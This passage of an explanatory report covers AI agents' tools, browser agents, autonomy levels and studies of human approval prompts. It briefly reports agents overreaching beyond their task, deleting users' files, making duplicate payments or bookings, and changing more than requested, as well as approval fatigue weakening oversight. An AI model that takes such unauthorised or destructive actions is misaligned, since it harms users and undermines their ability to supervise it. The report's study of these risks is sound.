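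Whether an action can be undone also depends on the available tools. The to-do service returned the number 7 for the entry "renew passport", and the model could later use that number to request that the entry be deleted. If the plugin offered no way to delete entries, the user would have to remove it by hand. Fielding and colleagues describe the same pattern for the web in general. A server that creates something can return its address, and a DELETE request to that address may undo the creation. Undoing a DELETE is less certain, because the standard allows the server either to destroy the data or only to stop offering it at that address.

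A request that is safe to repeat may still be impossible to undo. The HTTP standard by Fielding and colleagues calls a request "idempotent" if sending it several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. Deleting entry 7 twice leaves the same list as deleting it once, even if nobody can restore the entry. A payment made by POST is not guaranteed to be idempotent. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the payment may or may not have gone through, and a second attempt could pay twice. The standard therefore advises software not to retry such a request automatically unless it can tell that a repeat is harmless or that the first attempt never took effect. An agent loop could defeat this precaution if the harness reports the broken connection to the model, the model calls the payment tool again, and the harness treats that call as a new request.

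Some changes can be reversed only with another person's cooperation, such as a purchase that the seller has to refund. Others can only be corrected by adding to them, as when the user sends a second email to explain the first. Restoring a record also doesn't reverse what people did in the meantime. If the agent enters the wrong date in the travel plans and a relative books a hotel for that night, correcting the date doesn't cancel the booking.

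A change that reaches more people can be harder to undo, because more of them may have copied it or acted on it, but reach and reversibility are separate. A misspelling on a company's home page may reach thousands of people and take seconds to fix, while deleting the only copy of a photograph is permanent but affects perhaps one person. The labels that OpenAI requires on plugin tools cover roughly the same three questions. But each label applies to the tool in general, so a file-editing tool has the same label whether it is editing a shopping list or the settings that keep a company's website running.

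### What agents' tools can do

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) measured how many of the tools available to agents can change things. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of such servers. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. The servers date from November 2024 to February 2026.

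Stein then had Claude classify the tools. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse data or concepts, and action tools directly modify something outside the model. A separate classification distinguishes narrow tools, which work in a constrained setting such as a single company's API, from general tools, which work in open settings such as the web or a whole computer. Searching Ticketmaster for tickets is narrow perception, and searching the web with DuckDuckGo is general perception. Sending cryptocurrency through Coinbase is a narrow action, and controlling a computer's mouse is a general one.

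People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning independently classified samples of the tools and servers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of tools when classifying them as perception, reasoning or action, but on only 72% of servers when classifying them as narrow or general. They also often disagreed with one another about the servers.

Stein counted downloads to estimate use. Action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. The mix of tools that developers published does not fully explain this. Over the whole period, action tools made up 36% of tools but 65% of downloads, while perception tools made up about half of tools but less than a third of downloads.

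General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, mainly because of software that controls a browser or a computer. About 94% of general server downloads were of servers that could act, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow. Tools that can change things therefore often have the fewest built-in limits on what they can change.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States. AI systems also helped write many of the tools. Stein found signs of their involvement in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

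To judge the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools belonged to occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with far more action tools than its high stakes would predict. The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein says these servers can execute payments, but the chart's label is "any tools for payments", which might include some that only display invoices. Many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency, where there are fewer ways to reverse a transaction.

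An occupation's score is a rough guide to what a particular tool can do. For example, Stein notes that medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions. An "action tool" does not always perform an external action, either. The category includes logging in and running code in a sealed environment, and a mouse click counts as an action whether it opens a menu or buys a flight. Conversely, a perception tool that opens web addresses can disclose a passport number. Stein suggests that future classifications could account for how long an action's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them.

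The study's main weakness is that it uses downloads as a proxy for tool calls. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not which of its tools an agent then used. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server had 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, each installation would add 15 uses of action tools and five of perception tools, even if the agent only read pages. Part of the rise to 65% could therefore come from the popularity of a few servers with many action tools.

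Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and they leave out the ready-made connections people switch on in products such as Claude. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers were trying out. On Smithery, which counts uses differently, software and IT had a somewhat smaller share, at 80%. The figures are good evidence that developers increasingly gave their agents the means to act, but much weaker evidence of how often the agents acted.

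### When people act on what a chat assistant writes

A chat assistant with no tools can also affect the world, because people follow its suggestions. Someone might sell their shares or stop taking a medicine because of an answer in a chat, and either could do far more harm than an agent's edit to a travel plan. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel counted such effects in their efficacy ratings. Reserving the term "external action" for tool calls may therefore seem arbitrary.

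The deletion test even seems to support this objection, since a user who has read an answer still remembers it after deleting the chat. If it counts as a change when a website's operator learns a passport number, it should arguably count when a user comes to believe something false. The definition can avoid this result only by treating the user as part of the conversation. This is reasonable because the user asked for the answer and can decide what to do about it, whereas the operator receives the passport number whether or not the user would have agreed to send it.

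A chat assistant's text has an effect only if a person decides to act on it. That person can ask a doctor about a suggested medicine, rewrite a drafted letter before sending it, or do nothing. Stein similarly writes that misaligned or mistaken agents with only reasoning tools "can deceive users, but not act themselves." Deception can make the person's decision much worse, but they still have a chance to notice the problem before anything happens. When a harness runs a tool call without asking, the user may find out only afterwards. Advice can still do harm, and a chat assistant that gives the same bad advice to a million people could cause more damage than most agents.

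The reply is weakest when the person doesn't look at what they are doing. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to free up disk space, copies the command it suggests into a terminal (a window for typing commands to the computer) and runs it without reading it. The command deletes their photographs. They decided to trust the assistant without ever deciding to delete the photographs. The result is the same as if a coding agent had run the command with automatic approval.

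Expertise does not always prevent this. In October 2005 Mike Dierken, a participant in a web standards discussion, gave a Flickr address as an example of a dangerous link. He reported that when he pasted it into his browser, Flickr deleted his picture.

Someone who pastes a single command still has more control than the user of an unattended agent. They choose when and on which computer to run it, and the model cannot respond to the result unless they copy it back into the chat. But when a command fails, people often paste in the error message, run the next command the assistant suggests, and repeat this until the problem goes away. A person who does this without reading what they paste forms an agent loop with the model, doing by hand what a harness does automatically. They might even be safer with a coding agent that asks before each command, since its harness can refuse forbidden commands,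 while a terminal will run almost anything the user has permission to run.

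## What a browser adds: from listed functions to any web page

People do much of their business on the internet through a browser. A browser agent is a model that uses one the same way, by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. It can therefore use services that have never published a function for it to call.

Restaurant booking is a good task for comparing a browser agent with a plugin, because OpenAI has offered it both ways. The reservation service OpenTable was a launch partner for ChatGPT plugins in 2023, and again for the browser agent Operator, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI's first AI Agent is here* describes a demonstration in which Operator used OpenTable to find and book a table.

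### One table for four, booked twice

Suppose a user wants a table for four at a particular restaurant at 7 p.m. on Friday. In the plugin version, the reservation service has published a search function and a booking function. The model calls the search function with the restaurant's name, the date, the time and the number of people. The service returns two free times, 6:30 and 7:15, and the assistant asks which the user prefers. The user picks 7:15, the model calls the booking function, and the service returns a confirmation number.

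In the browser version, the harness sends the model a screenshot. The model returns a tool call for one mouse or keyboard action, such as a click 412 pixels from the left edge and 230 from the top. The harness performs the action and sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the same cycle in OSWorld, a test of agents on desktop computers. A run there ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a fixed limit on steps, or when something crashes.

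Some agents also receive an accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen buttons, fields and text that exists mainly for screen readers. If the site's developers labelled a button properly, the model can select it by its label, such as "Complete reservation", instead of estimating its position.

The table counts the actions on an imaginary but ordinary booking site where the user is already signed in.

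| Part of the task | Through the plugin | Through the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Find the restaurant | Its name goes into the search call | Open the site, click the search box, type the name, press Enter, click the right result (5 actions) |
| Set the party size, date and time | They go into the same call | Open three menus and choose from each, then press "Find a table" (7 actions) |
| Take the 7:15 table | The booking call | Click the time, tick the box for the cancellation terms, press "Complete reservation" (3 actions) |
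| Total | 2 tool calls | 15 actions |

With the plugin, most mistakes are in the values the model gives the booking function. The model may get Friday's date wrong or choose another restaurant with the same name. If the user needs a high chair and the function has no field for requests, the model cannot pass the request on. If the restaurant does not use the service, the plugin cannot book a table there.

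The browser agent can get the same values wrong, and it can also misread or mishandle the page. The party size may switch back to two when the date changes. The list of times may move between the screenshot and the click, so the agent selects 9:15. If the last page loads slowly, the agent may press the button again and book two tables. But it can also type "high chair, please" into the notes field, and it can use the restaurant's own website if that is the only place to book.

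More actions also mean more chances for error. If each action had a 99% chance of being right and no mistake could be corrected, a task with two calls would succeed 98% of the time, and one with 15 actions only 86%. This underestimates browser agents, which see the result of each click and can often recover. But the way errors accumulate helps explain how a model that rarely misses a button can still fail at long tasks.

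### What the agent can reach

A plugin's description lists everything the model can do with it. A browser agent also has a short list of tools, but clicking and typing have no fixed effect. A click can open a menu, cancel a reservation or pay a deposit, depending on what is under the pointer. The agent can therefore do whatever the pages it can reach allow, and nobody has listed those actions in advance. Browser agents were also a main cause of the growth in general-purpose tools that Stein measured.

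This weakens the harness's permission checks. With a plugin, the harness can ask the user before every call to the booking function, but when it receives a click at a pair of coordinates, the call doesn't show whether the click will book anything. Something has to interpret the page, usually a model. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for approval before significant actions and had a second model watch for suspicious behaviour. Ordinary code can still check a page's address, so products can reliably block whole websites even where they can't reliably identify a purchase.

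The agent may also be able to use the person's accounts. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with later requests. The site treats whoever sends the cookie as the signed-in user, so an agent in the same browser needs no password. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for tasks that need these logins, on sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, its agent Gemini Spark can reach every site the user can when it works in their local browser, and will share details such as their name and contact information with third parties when a task requires it.

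A plugin for booking restaurant tables would have access to one account at one service. An agent booking a table in the user's own Chrome could also open their email, their bank account and their employer's internal pages, none of which it needs for the booking.

An agent with its own browser starts without these logins, but it can acquire logins as the user signs in to sites. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused for the user to sign in, and cookies then persisted between sessions. If a user signed in to a shop in March, the agent might therefore still have had access to that account in April.

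A browser agent can use a website without the site's cooperation. OpenAI promoted Operator as needing no custom connection to a service, and a restaurant with an ordinary booking page may receive reservations from agents without knowing it. Some sites resist with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, and Amazon has sued the AI search company Perplexity over shopping by its browser agent.

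Some agents identify themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes a cryptographic signature on each request that lets a site's operator verify that the request came from ChatGPT. The signature applies to a browser that OpenAI runs. An agent in the user's own Chrome sends its requests from the same browser and with the same cookies as the user, so the operator will find it much harder to tell the agent from the user.

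A browser agent also needs broad permissions. A person who installs OpenAI's Chrome extension may have to let it "read and change all your data on all websites", along with their browsing history, bookmarks and downloads. OpenAI adds narrower controls in Codex, its coding agent, which by default asks before using each new website. The user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or refuse. Even permission for a single email site could cover reading a message, sending one and deleting the whole inbox, which is far more than a plugin's function covers. Distinguishing between these actions depends on further confirmations during the task.

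### The products and their pauses

Operator launched in January 2025 for US subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan. It worked in a remote browser, which the user could take over at any time. In July 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced Operator's successor, which had a text-only browser, a terminal and access to APIs as well as the visual browser. It could also read from connected apps, for example to summarize an inbox. These connections were the feature most like plugins, but the agent could change things in those services only after the user logged in through its browser.

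Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, both from 2025, were complete browsers with an assistant built in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) invited users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. *Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026) lists browsing tools whose public documents describe a confirmation step before irreversible actions. Comet is not on the list, so Perplexity seems to have documented any such step poorly, though Comet may still ask for confirmation in practice.

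OpenAI has since retired its 2025 products. ChatGPT Work replaced ChatGPT agent, and Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. ChatGPT Work can use a cloud browser that keeps running when the user's computer is off. In July, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to use it only on public websites that required no sign-in or payment. By August users could sign in, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the browser stores cookies but not passwords.

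ChatGPT Work can also use the person's own browser. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI expanded its Chrome extension so that ChatGPT could send messages, fill out forms and download files on sites where the person was signed in (OKDIARIO, *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome*, 2026).

In January 2026, Google launched auto browse, which lets Gemini scroll, click and type in a marked tab of the user's desktop Chrome (9to5Google, 2026). In November, Google extended this kind of control to desktop applications (*Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*). Gemini works in a separate background window, so the user can keep using the computer.

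| Product | Where it works | When it pauses for the user | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | Remote browser | For logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs; before significant actions such as an order or an email; the user must watch on email and financial sites | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Virtual computer | For logins; before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase; the user must watch critical tasks such as sending email | OpenAI |
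| Gemini auto browse (January 2026) | The user's Chrome | For permission to use saved passwords; at the final button when buying or posting | 9to5Google |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser (August 2026) | Remote browser | Before each new website, by default; for sign-in | MacStories |
| ChatGPT's Chrome extension (October 2026) | The user's browser | Before each new website; before using browsing history or moving files | OKDIARIO |
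| Gemini on the Mac (November 2026) | Applications the user selects, and the web | Before "key actions" | Google |

Google's announcement does not define "key actions", but Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps*, citing Bloomberg, mentions logins, payments and sensitive actions.

Approving a website is separate from approving an action, so a user can loosen the check on websites and keep the one on actions. According to Notebookcheck, someone who lets ChatGPT's cloud browser open a booking site still has to confirm each booking and payment.

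At its launch, auto browse had a firmer pause than the others because users had to press the buy button themselves, with the shop's own page showing them the price and delivery date. When an agent asks for approval in a chat and then presses the button itself, the user may see only the model's description of the purchase. If the model has misread the page, that description will be wrong too.

Users can also ask the model to pause. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026) cites one of OpenAI's example requests, in which the user tells ChatGPT to fill in a registration form but "stop before submitting". This is sensible, but the model could overlook the instruction.

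More pauses do not always make an agent safer. A columnist for The Free Press Journal who tried auto browse in October 2026 warned that pauses fail in their purpose if users tap "yes" out of habit. Pauses also take time. Realtid's *Techjournalistens dom* summarizes tests of AI browsers by Victoria Song of The Verge, who found that even filling a shopping cart was often slow and needed continual confirmation. A user who had to approve every click would book a restaurant table faster without the agent.

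### How well browser agents work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on longer work than the original OSWorld. It has 108 tasks on a desktop computer, many of them involving web services such as email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank's site, respond to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

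The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with a limit of 500 steps, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The researchers check the final state of each task against an average of about 27 checkpoints. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that a task counts as complete only with a full score, while the partial score is the average over all 108 tasks. The tasks the agent didn't complete therefore earned about 43% of the available credit on average. For example, an agent might earn partial credit for filling in an expense claim correctly without submitting it.

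OpenAI later reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but with partial scoring. The comparable figure is 54.8%, and the 72.6% doesn't show how many tasks the agent finished.

The same Claude model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older test, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Agents needed about 30 steps per task there and about 318 in OSWorld 2.0. According to the researchers, the agents lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work, but they rarely failed at basic clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

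A restaurant booking is much more like the two-minute tasks, so 20.6% is a poor estimate of how often an agent would succeed at it. But the researchers ran their own copies of websites, partly to avoid changing layouts and blocks on automated visitors. An agent on the open web has to deal with both.

Press reports can make the evidence on everyday browsing sound stronger than it is. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026), a TechRadar article, covers a study that Kazlauskas had published the month before for Decodo, which sells tools for collecting web data. The study uses makers' documents to score 45 browsing tools on ten capabilities, including filling in forms and completing a purchase. A tool receives two points if the documents clearly claim a capability, one for a partial claim, and none if they do not mention it.

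Kazlauskas's team then tried some of the tools and lowered the scores of five. Devin, a coding agent, completed only two of ten tasks without an error, and Comet's score fell from 6 to 4 out of 20. Apart from these changes, the ranking mostly measures how clearly companies describe their products. It also appears to count one product twice, as "Gemini in Chrome" and "Chrome Gemini".

Of the 35 tools whose makers clearly claim that their products can carry out multi-step tasks, 18 have no documented confirmation step before an irreversible action. Some of these may ask for confirmation anyway, but a customer can't know that before trying them.

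Visa, the payments company, tested how well AI agents can shop and published the results in November 2026. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that 22 agents each made 15 attempts to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the customer. It had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window or compatibility with a child's games console, but volunteered only some of them. About 57% of the attempts succeeded. Agents running Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse models did best, at 82%.

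To succeed, a shopping agent had to ask what else the person wanted, and many agents bought the wrong product or suggested nothing suitable. An agent that used only a shop's published functions could fail in the same way, so the test measures how well agents find out what a person wants more than how well they handle web pages.

ShellBench, another test from November 2026, covers personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and bills. It compared 12 models over 53,100 runs, according to Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026). UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays TechCrunch's account of the results. The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions, and even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in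 40.3% of cases.

Scores also depended on the harness. One version of Meta's Muse scored 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The researchers did not test the companies' own consumer products, which have different harnesses and may perform better or worse.

### Whether a browser makes a system an agent

A model does not need a browser to be an agent. A coding agent with a command line can delete a folder or send an email without opening a web page, and it can book a table if the reservation service accepts requests from programs. Agents that work on a screen may also use commands. *LongHorizon-Harness* gives its agent a command line alongside the mouse and keyboard for the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, whereas the benchmark's main baselines typically use only the mouse and keyboard.

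A model can also use a browser without being an agent. In Chat mode, OpenAI's October extension can read the user's open tabs but does not control them. In a demonstration described by OKDIARIO, a user with several furniture shops open asked which sofa would best suit their flat, and ChatGPT recommended one of the seven it found. In Work mode, the extension can take control of the same tabs, with the same browser and logins.

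A user could dictate every click by saying "open the calendar", then "choose Friday", then "press the button". The model would change things on the web by turning each instruction into a mouse action, but the user would choose all the steps.

In Anthropic's Chrome extension, as in Claude Code, the model chooses the steps even when the user has to approve each one. A user who selects "Allow this action" permits only that action, and Claude asks again before the next. The user can also change how often it asks. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* explains that one version of the side panel approves actions automatically by default, while Claude screens its own actions and pauses when it finds something that needs approval. Switching to manual approval makes the system less autonomous, but it still has the same browser.

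Still, browsers and agents go together for a practical reason. A plugin can book a table in two calls, and a person might reasonably ask for each one. With a browser, the same task might take fifteen clicks, and hardly anyone would dictate those when they could make them themselves in a minute. A plugin is therefore useful without a loop, but a browser is of little use for acting on websites unless the model runs in one.

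Websites may now bring listed functions into the browser. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes support for WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a web page offer tools to an agent that has the page open. A reservation site could offer search and booking functions, which would reduce the fifteen actions to two calls again. Unlike the 2023 plugins, these tools need no installation, and they work within the user's signed-in session on that site. They are available only while the page is open. If a site offers no tools, ChatGPT may still manage the task by clicking and typing.

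## Autonomy: who decides the next step

Autonomy is **the extent to which a system is set up to work without its user's involvement**. It can vary even when two people use the same browser agent with the same model and logins. One might approve every click, while the other types a request and comes back when the task is done.

This is close to the definition of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention (loosely, whatever prompts an action) and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day, working through large numbers of calculations unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

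Autonomy is also separate from capability. A developer can build an agent that scores well on tests and still make it consult the user before every action, or let a much weaker one do a simple, well-defined job unsupervised. So a developer worried about what an agent might do can take away some of its tools or involve the user more.

### One request, five roles

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. Their example is an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with its user. The user asks it to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release. The model, the tools and the request are the same at every level.

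1. **Operator.** The user plans the research and does most of it. When they open a search engine, the agent suggests queries, and when they read a report, they can ask for a summary. The agent takes no action unless the user requests or accepts it.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work, perhaps keeping the data analysis and handing over the reading. Both then work in parallel. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over its part.
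3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work but asks for the user's views on the way, such as which part of the literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent displays its plan only for information. It contacts the user when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential.
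5. **Observer.** The agent chooses the research questions, downloads the data, writes the code and delivers the report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch.

Levels 3 and 4 can look alike because the agent asks the user questions at both. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the final report, while at level 4 it might already have chosen a casual document with bullet points and only ask whether the user approves.

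A low autonomy level does not guarantee that a person is involved. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent, so two programs could collaborate closely at level 2 with no person watching.

The paper also proposes a way to measure autonomy. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and the agent counts as level 5 if it succeeds often enough. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. Because the level depends on how much involvement the agent needs to succeed, a more capable model could receive a higher rating even if its developer hasn't changed how it is designed to treat the user. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

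### Why the same scale gives Operator a 2 and other browser agents a 5

Kevin Feng and colleagues list OpenAI's Operator at level 2. Feng is also an author of the AI Agent Index, which uses the same scale but puts browser agents at levels 4 and 5.

They were partly rating different products. The high ratings in the Index fit Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, where Staufer and colleagues found no way for the user to be involved between the request and the result. They rated ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, at levels 2 to 4 and classed it as a chat application.

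But even that one product covers three levels, partly because of how the scale is defined. Level 2 includes systems whose work the user can take over at any point. Operator had a takeover mode for this, and OpenAI said that it neither collected nor took screenshots of what the user typed in that mode. However, someone who asked Operator to book a table had to take over only for things like entering a password. They could wait until the agent needed a login or approval for the booking, which fits Feng and colleagues' description of an approver at level 4.

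Operator is therefore at level 2 if rated by what its user could do, and roughly at level 4 if rated by what its user had to do. The second rating fits the definition of autonomy better, because a takeover button doesn't involve users in the work unless they press it, though the button still matters for safety. A rating would be more informative if it gave both the least user involvement a system requires and the most it allows.

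### Directing, approving and interrupting

People often describe any of the following as having a "human in the loop". The examples come from booking a restaurant table.

| What the person does | Example | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Directs a step | Types "open the calendar and choose Friday" | Nothing |
| Approves a step | Clicks "Allow" when the agent proposes to press "Complete reservation" | The run waits |
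| Approves a plan | Accepts a list of five steps before the agent starts | The run waits at the start, then continues without them |
| Interrupts | Stops the agent on noticing that it has opened the wrong restaurant's page | The run continues |

When a user approves steps instead of directing them, the agent proposes each step and the user only has to decide whether to object. The user sees only the option the agent has chosen. If the agent proposes a restaurant table at 9:15, the user can refuse, but the approval prompt may not show that 7:15 was free.

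Older work on automation made finer distinctions. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* describes a ten-level scale from that work. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few for a person to choose from. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. If the person doesn't respond, the computer goes ahead, whereas an unanswered permission prompt stops the run.

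Approving a plan lets the user judge the purpose of the work, which may be hard to see from a single command. It also takes one decision instead of thirty. But the user gives up control over details the agent cannot know when it writes the plan. A user who approves "Find a flight and book the cheapest" does not yet know that the cheapest ticket is non-refundable and leaves at 5 a.m. Confirmations during the task are a compromise. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred them to a single confirmation at the end.

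*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews that experiment among other work, and reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners about permission requests and a survey of another 115. It recommends that products let users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, and the reverse. Someone who refuses a command to delete a folder may want to keep that folder, or may not want the agent to delete anything. If the harness passes only the refusal to the model, the model may propose a different command with the same effect.

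Interrupting is the least demanding arrangement for someone busy with other work, but it only works if they notice the problem in time. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), 57% said they watched a coding agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). About half had intervened because it chose a poor approach or changed more than they had requested, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers thus seem to interrupt more to steer the agent than to prevent damage.

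### How people use this freedom in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers people's use of Claude Code and tool calls from customers who build products on Claude. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users worked differently. The earlier rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause.

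Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model can finish the same work in half the time without being less independent. A turn may also be long only because the agent is waiting for a slow program.

People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

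That is plausible, since someone who approves each action can refuse it beforehand and has less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. About 91% of the experienced users' turns ran without interruption, and the figures don't show whether someone was watching closely or had left the room.

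The model also affects how autonomous a run is, because it can stop to ask the user a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Of the stops Anthropic analysed, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to seek approval for an action. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues emphasise the developer's design.

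The survey by Wu and colleagues supports giving users a large say in how independently an agent works. Developers rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Some developers closely supervised agents even during testing, while others let them plan on their own.

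For the products that customers had built, Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats the figures on human involvement as upper bounds. Its checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. However, customers may have had people review the results later, which Anthropic could not see. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

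The 0.8% is a share of calls, so it is a poor measure of how many runs do something permanent. An agent that reads a hundred files and then emails a customer makes one irreversible call in 101, yet the email may be the purpose of the run. In the sample, 0.8% is nearly 8,000 calls. Anthropic could not tell tests from real use, so some of these calls may have been tests.

### Does approving each step keep a person in charge?

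The case for approving each step is that the harness will not run a tool call until the user agrees. But this puts the user in charge only if they read and understand what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the product's permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which shows that the same people are willing to refuse Claude when they have something substantial to judge. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many bad commands users approved, since people may reject a plan just because they want it changed.

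Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A harness that learned from a tired user's approvals would keep approving the kinds of requests the user had stopped reading.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, and 61% of them also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Actions such as deleting data or reading a password file can do damage that never shows up in the finished code.

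Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review the remaining approval requests less closely. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more requests. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

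Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` shows only the command, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, so the user has to guess the effect.

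In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that rules people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving actions individually or using an automated reviewer. The study had 113 people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Those in the rules group first wrote four rules about which consequences to allow.

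Participants who approved actions individually let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones. In the group with rules, people approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. The rules had affected which actions became prompts, so the higher rate doesn't prove that writing rules made anyone less careful. The first group's result is still the best evidence here for step-by-step approval, because people stopped about 60% of the actions they should have stopped, though they had only 18 actions to consider and no other work to do.

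### Replacing the person with an automated check

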